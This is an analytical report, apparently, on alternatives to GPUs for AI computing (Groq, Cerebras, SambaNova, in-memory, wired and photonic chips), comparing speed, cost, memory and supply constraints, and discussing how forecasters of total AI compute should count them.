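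Case-by-case review gives officials a chance to notice a chip that the formula rates incorrectly, but they would need to know what to look for. They could ask for measured tokens per second instead of specifications, but those measurements go out of date quickly. An AMD MI355X sold in February based on such a test would have been 19 times as fast by May.

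## What current alternatives to the GPU gain, and what limits them

Alternatives to the GPU show their largest gains in tokens per second for a single user. Most shorten the distance between a model's weights and the arithmetic units, and by late 2026 independent testers had measured speeds several times higher than those of GPUs. But a chip that answers one user faster may be no better than a GPU, or even worse, in answers per dollar, answers per watt, and training. Forecasts of total computing power therefore have to treat these measures separately.

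### Groq's on-chip memory

A Groq chip holds a slice of the model in on-chip memory instead of HBM, and a compiler (the program that turns the model into instructions) sets in advance what every chip will do on every clock cycle. According to Nvidia, this schedule matters as much as the memory, because when many chips share one layer of a model, they have to combine their results before the next layer can start. With few users the messages between chips are short, so most of the delay comes from choosing a link, synchronising the two ends and settling conflicts between messages. A fixed schedule removes most of that work. Each chip can also send the first part of a result while it calculates the rest.

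The best independent measurement of the Groq 3 comes from Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis recorded 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion weights, after an input of 100,000 tokens. The next-fastest public service reached about 870. The Groq system's speed was nearly the same with an input of 10,000 tokens.

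That fourfold lead is hard to interpret. Artificial Analysis sent its 50 requests one at a time to a private system, while the rival services were also serving other customers. The test therefore measured the system's top speed but not how many users could get that speed at once. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) suggests that the runner-up was a Cerebras machine. If so, the lead over GPUs is more than fourfold. Nvidia also showed the same model running at 10,996 tokens per second, a figure it described as self-reported.

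A single rack of 256 Groq chips can hold Gemma 4 31B but not the largest models. For those, Nvidia pairs the rack with its Rubin GPUs. The GPUs can handle prefill and pass the key-value cache to the Groq chips for decode. They can also keep the cache and run the attention step, while the Groq chips do the rest of each layer. Alternatively, a small model on the Groq chips can draft tokens for a large model on the GPUs to check. Nvidia says the combination runs a model with two trillion weights at three to five times the speed of Rubin alone. Nvidia labels its chart for a model of that size a projection, although Tom's Hardware describes the figure as Nvidia's own measurement.

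Nvidia licensed the technology from Groq. In December 2025, Groq announced that the licence was non-exclusive, that its founder Jonathan Ross and president Sunny Madra would join Nvidia, and that Groq would remain independent. The announcement gave no price, so the $20 billion figure comes from press reports. The deal's structure avoided a formal merger review, and two US senators complained that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name". Groq now plans to run Nvidia's version of the chip in its own cloud service.

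Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera Rubin Platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia has scheduled two more Groq chips, the LP35 and LP40, alongside its next GPU generations. Since the deal, a forecaster who follows Nvidia's product plans would know to expect these chips, but a trend fitted only to Nvidia's GPUs would still leave them out.

Nvidia (2026) announced full production of the system in August 2026, with the cloud company Nebius as the first to adopt it. Fractile is the other company building chips around on-chip memory that has drawn a large potential customer, but it is at an earlier stage. Its chips put memory and arithmetic on the same die, so they should gain in decode for the same reason as Groq's and have the same shortage of space.

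### How many chips a 70-billion-weight model needs

At 8 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 GB. Dividing that by the memory on each chip gives the minimum number of chips needed to hold the weights.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 1 | 10 GB |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 1 | 218 GB |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 2 | 18 GB |
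| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 140 | none |
| Groq, first version | 0.23 GB | 305 | almost none |

These numbers leave little or no memory for users' caches. Patel and Singh calculate that one user with 128,000 tokens of context on Llama 3 70B needs a 42.9 GB key-value cache at 16-bit precision, which would fill another 86 Groq 3 chips. A whole rack of 256 chips could therefore hold the model and one such cache, while a single Rubin GPU could hold five alongside the model. With 8-bit caches, the rack could hold two.

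Splitting the model across 140 chips also makes its speed depend on the links. Suppose first that the chips work one after another, each passing its result to the next. Producing a token then means reading all 70 GB at the speed of one chip:

70 GB ÷ 150 TB/s = 467 microseconds, or about 2,100 tokens per second

If all 140 chips could read their shares at the same time, the reading would take 3.3 microseconds, which would allow 300,000 tokens per second. But the chips then have to combine results, typically twice per layer, and Llama 3 70B's 80 layers make that 160 exchanges per token. Groq 3 takes 350 nanoseconds to pass a message between chips, so even if every exchange needed just one such step, the messages alone would take 56 microseconds per token, which lowers the ceiling to about 18,000 tokens per second.

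Real systems run well below that. The speed Artificial Analysis measured works out to about 290 microseconds per token, for a model less than half this size. Memory bandwidth probably no longer limits the speed of a Groq system serving one user, so doubling it again might gain very little. A forecaster who expected token speeds to rise in step with on-chip bandwidth would make the same mistake as one who relied on a GPU's peak FLOP/s.

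The effect on cost is easier to estimate for Cerebras. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) estimates that the parts for one CS-3, the machine built around a single WSE-3 wafer, cost about $450,000, including a supporting server. Two would cost $900,000 before any profit for Cerebras. An H100, which can hold the same model, has sold for roughly $30,000. The two CS-3s would therefore have to produce about 30 times as many tokens as the H100 to match its hardware cost per token.

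### Cerebras's wafer-sized chips

Cerebras avoids most of the traffic between chips by leaving the wafer's 84 dies joined and running wires across the strips between them. So much silicon will always have some defects, so Cerebras makes the cores very small, builds 970,000 of them and switches on 900,000, routing data around the bad ones. About half of the wafer's area is memory.

This works for large models too. In May 2026, Cerebras reported running Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights, at 981 tokens per second in an independently verified test. My AI News' *Cerebras Runs Trillion-Parameter AI Model Nearly 7x Faster Than GPU Clouds* (2026) reports that this was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU cloud and 23 times that of the median one. The smaller ratio better reflects the difference in hardware, since typical GPU services are set up to serve many users cheaply rather than to run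 at top speed.

OpenAI's Ultrafast mode went live on Cerebras machines in August. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* says the mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 14 times faster. The launch is good evidence that an AI company will use wafer-sized chips for a leading model, but the speedup doesn't show how fast OpenAI could have made the model run on GPUs.

Memory capacity is the main limit. At 8 bits per weight, a single copy of a trillion-weight model fills the memory of 23 wafers, or about $10 million of CS-3 hardware. Cerebras can't easily add more memory because, as Gear Live reports, logic and memory already take up the whole wafer. Adding memory would leave less room for logic.

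Connecting more wafers is the obvious alternative, but each wafer has only 150 GB/s of bandwidth to the outside. Xie and colleagues call this the design's weakest part, though not a fatal one. Cerebras gives each wafer a group of consecutive layers, so the wafers only need to pass one small set of numbers per token. For a model like Llama 3 70B, that is about 16 kilobytes, which takes a tenth of a microsecond to send. Starting each transfer takes much longer, 5 microseconds on the CS-3. Across 23 wafers, this delay adds up to 110 microseconds per token, which limits the speed to about 9,000 tokens per second. The links become a serious problem when wafers have to send or receive large amounts of data, such as the key-value caches that arrive from GPUs handling prefill.

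The CS-4, announced in August 2026, cuts the delay to 2 microseconds and puts three wafers in a rack. It also doubles each wafer's speed with the same transistors, cores and memory. The Register concluded that Cerebras had simply raised the clock speed from about 1.4 to 2.8 gigahertz. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, likewise attribute the gain to more power and a higher clock speed, at around the same cost. A trend fitted to Cerebras's two latest machines would therefore include a doubling that the company can't repeat indefinitely, because power and heat rise with clock speed.

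Cerebras claims that the CS-4 produces ten times as many tokens per watt as the CS-3, according to ServeTheHome (2026). The higher clock speed can't explain much of that gain. The Register estimates that a CS-4 rack draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, or 40 to 47 per wafer, compared with 25 for the CS-3's wafer. Doubling the speed for 1.6 to 1.9 times the power would improve efficiency by a quarter at most. The rest would have to come from serving more users at once. The tenfold figure is best treated as a target until someone outside the company has tested it.

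Cooling also limits which data centres can house the machines. Cerebras cools the CS-3 with water at about 21°C, while Nvidia's 72-GPU racks can use water as warm as 45°C, which many data centres can supply for much of the year without chillers.

### Eight platforms compared

Golden and colleagues, at Harvard and Meta, compared these designs under common conditions. They covered Cerebras's CS-3, SambaNova's SN-40, the first Groq chip, Intel's Gaudi, Google's TPU v5e, and three GPUs (Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300X). They measured response times and power, but calculated the effects of batch size and of spreading a model over many chips, because they couldn't vary these on every machine.

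For a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, serving few users, all three of the less conventional designs beat the H100.

| Platform | Time per token (H100 = 100%) | Idle power, share of maximum | Where the advantage fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-3 | 23% | 80% | Larger batches, sooner in prefill than in decode |
| Groq, first version | 30% | not reported | Models that need many chips |
| SambaNova SN-40 | 49% | 40% | Small batches of a large model |
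| Nvidia H100 | 100% | 20% | Few users at high speed |

The ratios compare services more than chips, because Golden and colleagues accessed Groq's and SambaNova's chips through the companies' online services. Even at 8 bits, the model would fill the memory of 35 Groq chips. The results are useful for judging the performance a customer gets, but they don't measure what a single chip can do.

The best platform depends on the batch size. In a comparison using Llama 3.1 70B with 128,000 tokens of context, a platform counted as a best choice if no other beat it on both speed and energy per token. With one user, Cerebras was the best choice for prefill and decode. As the batch grew, SambaNova, the MI300X, the H100 and the TPU replaced it. Cerebras also had less of a lead on a larger model with 405 billion weights, where the H100 and MI300X were among the best choices even with one user.

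Even Cerebras's lead in prefill may be overstated. Prefill depends on arithmetic, and the comparison uses a peak of 125,000 trillion FLOP/s for the CS-3. Xie and colleagues point out that this figure applies only if the chip can skip seven of every eight operations because they involve zeros. Without skipping, they put the peak at 15,600 trillion. The comparison also uses 1,979 trillion for the H100, twice its 16-bit peak without skipping, so the CS-3's figure is inflated about eightfold and the H100's twofold. Golden and colleagues found that a CS-3 needs 0.54 times the power of H100s with the same peak. Counting only the operations each chip performs raises this to about 2.2 times. The decode results shouldn't change much, because they depend mainly on memory.

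Energy use per token depends heavily on how busy the machines are. A Cerebras system draws 80% of its maximum power even when idle. Golden and colleagues calculate that it has to be working at least 34% of the time to use as little energy per token as a cluster of 32 H100s. A busy public service could reach that level, but a company that bought one for occasional use might not.

Software was the other weak point. Getting a Llama model to run on nine racks of Groq chips took about a year and a half of coordination, and only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand worked. Preparing a model for the chips could take over an hour. Software problems like these limit how fast a new design can spread, but they are also the constraint most likely to have eased since the tests. The tests predate the Groq 3, and Nvidia has added support for Groq's chips to CUDA, the software most AI developers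 use.

The comparison also uses older hardware, with first-generation Gaudi and no Blackwell GPUs, so the exact ratios are out of date. The way the ranking changes with batch size should hold for longer, because it follows from how much memory each design has.

### SambaNova's dataflow chips

A GPU usually runs a model as a series of small programs, and often writes the result of one to memory before the next reads it. SambaNova's dataflow layout avoids these round trips to memory, which helps most when many operations can be joined together.

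In tests by Golden and colleagues, SambaNova's SN-30 chip ran attention, a large block of joined operations, 1.12 times as fast as an A100 GPU, but the A100 was up to seven times as fast on simple operations run separately. The SN-30 is an older SambaNova chip, and the A100 dates from 2020.

The SN-40 has about 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, less than the H100's 3.35 TB/s. SambaNova's service still took half as long per token in the Llama 8B test, probably because it spread the model over several chips. With large batches, the SN-40 was among the best platforms but did not clearly outperform the GPUs. This suggests that it is a useful competitor more than a jump in performance. The SN-40 also relies on HBM for its main working memory, so it faces much the same bandwidth limit as a GPU once programmers have combined all the operations they can.

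### Computing in or beside memory

Chips like d-Matrix's are designed to save energy by doing arithmetic where the data is stored. Patel and Singh cite figures for an older manufacturing process in which fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on the chip. Eight 8-bit weights fit in 64 bits, so fetching each weight takes roughly 160 to 325 picojoules. When serving a single user, the chip performs only two operations with each weight it fetches.

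With a hundred users, though, the chip can fetch the weight once and use it for all of them, and the energy per user falls to between 1.6 and 3.3 picojoules. Sharing the fetch this way removes much of the saving from moving memory closer. HBM also uses less energy than the memory in these figures, which reduces the saving further. The advantage of closer memory should last longest for key-value caches, which users don't share.

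The possible gain also depends on how much of the total energy goes on moving data. If that share is f and a new design cuts it by a factor of s, the improvement in work per watt is:

gain = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

If data movement takes 60% of a workload's energy, cutting that energy tenfold makes a chip about 2.2 times as energy-efficient, and eliminating it makes the chip 2.5 times as efficient. If data movement takes 30%, even eliminating it makes the chip only 1.4 times as efficient. Reducing data movement alone can halve the electricity needed for each calculation only if data movement uses at least half of that electricity.

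d-Matrix's own figures describe a card with 2 GB of fast memory and 150 TB/s of bandwidth. A 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits would need 35 of these cards, a quarter as many as the Groq 3 chips but still a lot. The company says that a rack can produce 30,000 tokens per second on a Llama model of this size at 2 milliseconds per token, which amounts to 60 users at 500 tokens per second each. Golden and colleagues did not test it, and a vendor's result for one model is thin support for a forecast. Patel and Singh consider this kind of chip the most promising near-term answer to the memory problem, but expect it to work alongside GPUs.

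### A model wired into the chip

Taalas builds a model's weights into its chip's circuits, so the chip isn't limited by the bandwidth needed to fetch them. Taalas says its first chip, with Llama 3.1 8B built in, produces about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. That is five times the speed Artificial Analysis measured for the Groq 3 on a model four times as large.

Like a Bitcoin mining chip, Taalas's chip is valuable only while people want the one calculation it performs. Suppose a wired chip does ten times as much work per dollar each year as a GPU, but its owner replaces the model after one year, while a GPU stays useful for five. Over their lifetimes, the wired chip does only twice as much work per dollar. If the model is out of date after six months, the two chips do the same amount of work per dollar.

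Model size also limits wired chips. At 8 billion weights per chip, a 70-billion-weight model would take nine chips and a trillion-weight model 125, each with a different part of the model built in. Key-value caches would still need ordinary memory. A wired chip could be an excellent buy for a small model that does a stable job, such as transcribing speech. Wired chips would add much more to total computing power if leading models stopped changing every few months, so the main figure to track is how long a model stays in use.

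### Light and analogue circuits

Photonic chips calculate with light, and analogue chips use physical quantities such as voltage or current instead of digital numbers. Both could in principle multiply matrices with very little energy. Researchers have run real neural networks on them, but only small ones. In 2023, IBM ran a speech recognition network with 45 million weights on analogue chips. A model with 70 billion weights is about 1,500 times larger.

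In 2025, Lightmatter ran an image recognition network and BERT, a language model from 2018, on a photonic processor with nearly the accuracy of ordinary chips. The processor performed about 65 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. An H100 GPU performs 989 trillion on 700 watts, or about 1.7 times as many per watt. Converting between light and electronic signals takes energy, as do the digital circuits around the optical part. Patel and Singh conclude that photonic computing isn't ready for production with leading models. On this evidence, it belongs in a forecast for the next few years only as a small chance of a surprise.

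### Which gains add to total computing power

Groq and Cerebras have the strongest evidence behind them, but their machines are much better on some measures than on others. The table shows how many H100s each of three racks equals on three measures.

| Rack | Peak arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3, 256 chips | 160 | 12,000 | 1.6 |
| Cerebras CS-4, three wafers | 76 | 39,000 | 1.7 |
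| Nvidia GB300, 72 GPUs | about 180 | about 170 | about 260 |

The GB300 rack counts as a few hundred H100s at most by any measure, but the Groq rack could count as fewer than two or as twelve thousand, depending on the measure. No single conversion would be right for both a user who wants one very fast answer and a company that wants to serve thousands of people. A forecast that adds up H100-equivalents by peak arithmetic would give the Groq rack slightly less weight than the GB300 rack.

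Faster response is the best-established gain. At the speed measured for the Groq 3, writing 5,000 tokens takes about 1.5 seconds, compared with 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second. An AI agent that works through hundreds of steps in sequence could finish a task far sooner. AI systems could therefore do research or write software much faster, even if the world's total output of tokens stayed the same.

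The alternatives usually deliver less throughput per dollar than GPUs. ServeTheHome notes that Nvidia's own curves show total efficiency dropping as Groq chips do more of the work, and that GPUs remain the best choice for users who can wait. Chips with on-chip memory have an advantage over GPUs only above a certain speed, and GPU makers keep raising that threshold. In SemiAnalysis's tests, Nvidia's GB300 produced 20 times as many tokens per GPU as the H100 at 40 tokens per second per user, and 100 times as many at 120.

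Buyers may still choose speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that promised 2.5 times the speed, and SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its AI budget on it in April 2026. If customers will pay that much more, a chip can earn more per dollar while producing fewer tokens, and its revenue would then be a poor guide to how much computing it adds. Nvidia presents Groq's chips as a complement to its GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects Groq's chips to take a quarter of the data-centre capacity used for coding, according to *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (Avcıoğlu, 2026).

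Claims about throughput per watt are the hardest to use in a forecast. Nvidia says that Groq racks paired with Rubin GPUs deliver 35 times the throughput per megawatt of Blackwell GPUs alone on trillion-weight models. Part of that gain comes from replacing Blackwell with Rubin, and a comparison at high speed favours the Groq chips for the reasons given above. The result is for the most demanding users, so forecasters can't apply it to the world's whole AI power supply.

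Current alternatives to the GPU show little sign of a jump in training. A widely used training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight to store the weights, gradients and optimizer state, so a 70-billion-weight model needs about 1.1 terabytes. That would fill about 2,240 Groq 3 chips before any training data was loaded, and Nvidia sells those chips for inference only. Cerebras can train large models by storing the weights outside the wafer and streaming them in. The slow links to the wafer matter less in training because each weight is used in many calculations once it arrives.

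But training mostly needs arithmetic, and Cerebras has no clear advantage there. A CS-3 performs about as many 16-bit operations per second as 13 to 16 H100s, depending on how many skipped operations its advertised figure includes. Its parts cost $450,000, or $28,000 to $36,000 per H100-equivalent, which is about what buyers have paid for an H100. The CS-4 halves this cost, but Nvidia's B200 also improves on the H100, with 2.5 times the peak speed at less than 2.5 times the price.

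## Whether new architectures escape shared shortages and win a market

A new chip adds to the world's computing power only as fast as factories can make it and customers can put it to work. A shortage of GPU parts could help a chip that needs different parts, but one that needs the same parts would have to wait for them too.

### The parts that ran short in 2025

A leading AI chip needs logic dies from the most advanced factories, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging to join the two. Almost all such chips use TSMC's CoWoS packaging process. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of the logic wafers made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes. It concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on production that year.

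The evidence of a shortage is stronger for packaging than for memory. Epoch AI compared the four companies' packaging needs with TSMC's capacity, so a share above 90% means the packaging lines had little room left. For HBM, it compared their needs with the value of all HBM sold, and that share could be just as high if the memory makers had spare capacity. The makers' order books are better evidence of a memory shortage. According to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had sold most of their 2026 supply by the spring, and demand should exceed supply for at least three more years.

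Memory also takes a growing share of spending on AI chip components. Epoch AI finds that its share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed at 13–14%. Total component spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

The packaging shortage may not ease quickly either. Based on industry reports that Epoch AI collected, CoWoS packaging capacity grew about 1.9-fold during 2025, to roughly 70,000 wafers a month, but should grow only about 1.4-fold during 2026.

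### Which designs avoid them

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips use HBM and advanced packaging, so they compete with Nvidia for the same supplies. Some custom chips will need even more of them. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes a Broadcom platform that can fit up to 12 stacks of HBM and over 6,000 square millimetres of silicon into one package, more than twice the area earlier methods allowed. SambaNova's chips also depend on HBM.

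Groq's and Cerebras's chips need neither HBM nor CoWoS, which together make up 78% of an ordinary AI chip's component cost. They hold their data in on-chip memory instead, which is much more expensive per gigabyte. Epoch AI puts HBM at $10 to $20 per gigabyte. A 5-nanometre wafer costs about $17,500, and Cerebras gives about half of each wafer to its 44 GB of memory, so the silicon alone costs about $200 per gigabyte. A shortage of HBM makes these chips more attractive for their speed, but HBM prices would have to rise at least tenfold before on-chip memory became the cheaper way to store a model.

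Groq's chips also only partly avoid the HBM shortage when Nvidia pairs them with GPUs to run the largest models, because each Rubin GPU in such a system carries 288 GB of HBM. The pairing would save HBM only if the Groq chips let each GPU serve more users than it could alone. That seems plausible at the high speeds where the Groq chips help most, but it probably isn't true for users who can accept slower responses.

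### Wafers

Even if the four largest designers used only 12% of advanced logic wafers, a design that needs only logic could not easily expand into the other 88%, because those wafers already have buyers, mostly makers of phones and computers. By spring 2026, TSMC's factories for chips of 5 nanometres and below were running at full capacity, and TSMC says a new factory takes two to three years to build.

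AI companies can afford to outbid phone makers for wafers. The parts of a Cerebras CS-3 cost $450,000, and paying double for the wafer would raise that by only about 4%. But Nvidia can also pay more, since logic makes up only 13% of the component cost of an ordinary AI chip. Groq chose Samsung in 2023 to make its next generation of chips. Samsung is a useful but small alternative, because TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity at these process sizes.

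Cerebras's CS-3 also performs less arithmetic per wafer than ordinary AI chips. The four designers used roughly 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025, and companies sold about 13 million H100-equivalents, or around 30 per wafer. A CS-3 uses a whole wafer and performs as much 16-bit arithmetic as 13 to 16 H100s. The CS-4 doubles that, so it performs about as much as an average wafer of ordinary AI chips.

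Suppose Cerebras obtained 1% of the world's advanced wafers, about 33,000 a year. Using them for CS-3s would add around 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 3–4% of the AI computing power companies sold in 2025, while using them for CS-4s would add 7–8%. The parts would cost about $15 billion, and TSMC would have to run its wafer-scale process at a volume it may not be able to reach. Even a very successful year for Cerebras would therefore be hard to see in a forecast of total arithmetic capacity, although it could greatly increase the supply of very fast answers.

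### Power and buildings

People in the industry disagree on whether chips or data centres are scarcer. In spring 2026, Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis said there were not enough chips to fill the data centres under construction. In September, however, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company "can ship significantly more" but had kept its forecast down partly because customers might not be able to install the chips on time (CRN, *Broadcom Q3 Results*, 2026). Tan mentioned both construction delays and memory shortages. Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia listed power, grid connections, memory and chip manufacturing as constraints (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative*, 2026).

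All of them could be right, since the limit can differ between companies and change within a few months. Local opposition adds to the uncertainty. It blocked or delayed $156 billion of US data-centre projects in 2025, by one count that Hindustan Times cites.

How a forecaster should count a new chip depends on whether chips or electricity are the binding constraint. If chips are, a chip that needs no HBM adds to the total. If electricity is, the new chip takes the place of a GPU, and the total changes only by the difference in work per watt. That change could reduce peak arithmetic. After the correction for skipped operations, the comparison by Golden and colleagues implies that a CS-3 needs about 2.2 times the power of H100s with the same peak. A site with a fixed power supply would have less than half as much peak arithmetic if its owner filled it with CS-3s instead. The owner might still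 prefer CS-3s, because customers pay extra for speed.

### Cheaper chips with a small share of spending

Even if suppliers can make a chip in volume and it offers better performance per dollar, customers may not buy it. Epoch AI measures the average performance per dollar of the chips companies bought, using TPP and constant 2025 prices. That average has grown about 49% a year since 2023. In late 2025, two chips were far above the average but accounted for little of the spending.

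| Chip | Performance per dollar, late 2025 (H100 = 1) | Share of spending, Q4 2024 | Share of spending, Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.0 | 51% | 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | 1.8 and 2.3 | 20% | 79% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| All others | about 2.4 | 25% | 15% |

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which offered about twice the H100's performance per dollar, went from 20% to 79% of spending in a year. Trainium2 and the TPU v6e offered four to six times the H100's performance per dollar, yet their combined share rose only from 4% to 5%. That share reached 9% in the second quarter of 2025 before falling, probably because Google was moving to the TPU v7, which Epoch AI counts in a separate group of other chips.

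A new chip's effect on the average depends on its share of spending, s, and on how many times better it is than the other chips, r:

gain in average performance per dollar = 1 + s × (r − 1)

In the fourth quarter of 2025, companies spent $60.1 billion on the chips in this dataset, including $2.97 billion on Trainium2 and the TPU v6e. That gives s = 4.9%. The two chips averaged 5.2 times the H100's performance per dollar and all the other chips averaged 2.18 times, so r = 2.4. The gain is 1 + 0.049 × 1.4, or about 1.07. The two chips therefore raised average performance per dollar by 7%, from 2.18 to 2.32 times the H100's. At 49% growth a year, that is about two months of progress.

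The table below applies the same formula to larger shares and to a chip ten times as good as its rivals. The time in brackets is how long the average would take to make the same gain if it grew 49% a year.

| Share of spending | Chip 2.4 times as good | Chip 10 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.07-fold (2 months) | 1.45-fold (11 months) |
| 20% | 1.3-fold (7 months) | 2.8-fold (2.6 years) |
| 50% | 1.7-fold (16 months) | 5.5-fold (4.3 years) |

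A chip 2.4 times as good could never produce a step-change in the average, because it would add only about two years of progress even if it took the whole market. A chip ten times as good could, but only once it had around a fifth of spending, and reaching that share would take time. If its share rose evenly from zero to 20% over three years, the average would grow about 41% a year faster than otherwise, and a forecaster would see a steeper trend instead of a jump.

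### How much of the advantage is real

Trainium2 and the TPU v6e look like better value than they would to an outside buyer, because Epoch AI prices them at what Amazon and Google pay to obtain them. For a TPU, that price is the production cost plus the margin of Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Nvidia's margin is usually higher than Broadcom's.

The difference in margins could explain most of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, while buyers pay around $37,000 per GPU for the GB200 version. If Nvidia sold the GPU for twice its production cost, or $12,800, its performance per dollar would rise from 1.8 to about 5 times the H100's, close to the TPU v6e's 5.9. This check is rough because the GB200 price also covers part of a general-purpose processor, but it suggests that Google gains more from avoiding Nvidia's margin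 than from a better design.

Google still saves money because it pays the lower price. Other companies may get part of that saving now that Google sells TPUs. It rents them out in its cloud, sells them to customers for their own data centres, and supplies them through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). The bank Morgan Stanley expects Google to earn a gross margin of about 30% on these sales. At that margin, a TPU v6e would offer about 4.1 times the H100's performance per dollar, still well above the GB300's 2.3 times. Epoch AI's figures don't include external sales, which had only recently begun when the figures came out.

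The data also leave out Groq and Cerebras. Including Cerebras would probably lower the average slightly, because its CS-3 provides no more peak arithmetic per dollar than an H100, and by late 2025 the average chip already provided more than twice as much per dollar as an H100.

### TPU shipments in 2026

TPU shipments grew sharply in 2026. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. The computing power shipped grew faster, doubling to about 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are more powerful.

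That is probably around a fifth of all AI computing power sold in the quarter. Epoch AI's spending data imply total sales of about 5.4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would have reached nearly 11 million by the third quarter of 2026. The estimate is rough, and if total sales grew more slowly, the TPU's share would be larger.

Doubling in one quarter is far faster than the market's growth of about 26% a quarter, but quarterly figures vary widely when a supplier changes from one chip to the next. CRN reports that Broadcom's shipments of custom AI chips, which include TPUs, more than tripled over a full year. If custom chips tripled every year while the whole market grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise by about a fifth each year and take nearly four years to double.

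Suppliers expect the growth to continue. Tan forecast that Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking would double to about $115 billion in 2027 and double again in 2028, and said demand was higher still. Google has also begun to develop TPUs with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, partly because Broadcom adds 15–20% to the price of the HBM it buys for Google. Memory makes up 63% of component costs, so avoiding that markup would cut them by roughly a tenth. ServerNews' *Заказы Google помогут MediaTek резко усилить позиции на рынке ИИ ASIC* cites a forecast by the research firm Counterpoint that shipments of the MediaTek TPUs will rise from about 400,000 in 2026 to almost 5 million in 2028.

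The MediaTek forecast is exposed to the same shortages as other forecasts. Counterpoint warns that meeting it would require both enough CoWoS capacity and a rival packaging process from Intel, which won't be ready for mass production before late 2027.

The TPU's success suggests that a rival to Nvidia can gain a substantial market share. But TPUs took about eleven years to reach a fifth of the market after Google first installed them in its own data centres in 2015, even with one of the world's richest companies as a guaranteed customer. Most other in-house chips are much further behind. Epoch AI notes that Meta and Microsoft make far fewer than Google and Amazon.

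### What slows a switch

Software is the most familiar obstacle. Counterpoint says companies need a huge amount of software integration and tuning before their own chips deliver the promised performance and energy savings (quoted in 聯合新聞網's *客製化晶片放量 市調機構：ASIC 出貨量到2027年將成長三倍*).

The cost of that work matters much less to a large buyer. If moving to a new chip takes $100 million of engineering, a company that spends $10 billion a year on chips can recover the cost within a year by saving 1%, while a company that spends $200 million a year would need to save 50%. A new architecture can therefore be worth adopting for a handful of large companies years before it is for everyone else.

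Another risk is that AI models change after a chip's design is final. OpenAI will have taken about two and a half years from starting to design Jalapeño to deploying it, and Epoch AI puts the typical working life of an AI chip at three to six years. A designer starting today therefore has to guess what models will look like five to eight years from now. Groq, for example, introduced its first chip in 2019, when a standard image recognition network had about 25 million weights and fitted easily into the chip's 0.23 GB of memory. A few years later, customers wanted language models that needed hundreds of these chips.

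More specialised chips run a greater risk of failing to win a market. According to *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025), fixed-function chips are rare in AI because most users need the same hardware to run many different models.

Long contracts also make it harder for buyers to switch. In late 2025, CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. Suppliers and chip designers sign even longer contracts. Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Broadcom agreed to supply components for Google's AI racks through to 2031.

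Contracts for existing chips may matter less than they seem to, because the market is growing so fast. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year, 60% of what exists at the end of the year is new, and its buyers could in principle have chosen other chips. Orders for future chips are a larger obstacle to new architectures. By September 2026, Broadcom was confident of shipping $350 billion of AI semiconductors over the following two years. When a start-up finishes a better chip in 2027, its best potential customers may have already committed much of their 2028 budgets, and its suppliers may have promised their capacity to others.

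### What speeds it up

A few very large buyers can change a market quickly, and Anthropic is the clearest example. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs. By September 2026, Broadcom planned to deliver 1 gigawatt of TPU capacity to Anthropic that year and another 5 gigawatts in 2027, with perhaps 10 more in 2028. Broadcom has also arranged for two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, to help finance more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. These plans are not guaranteed, since Verdict notes that Anthropic's use of some of the capacity depends on its continued commercial success.

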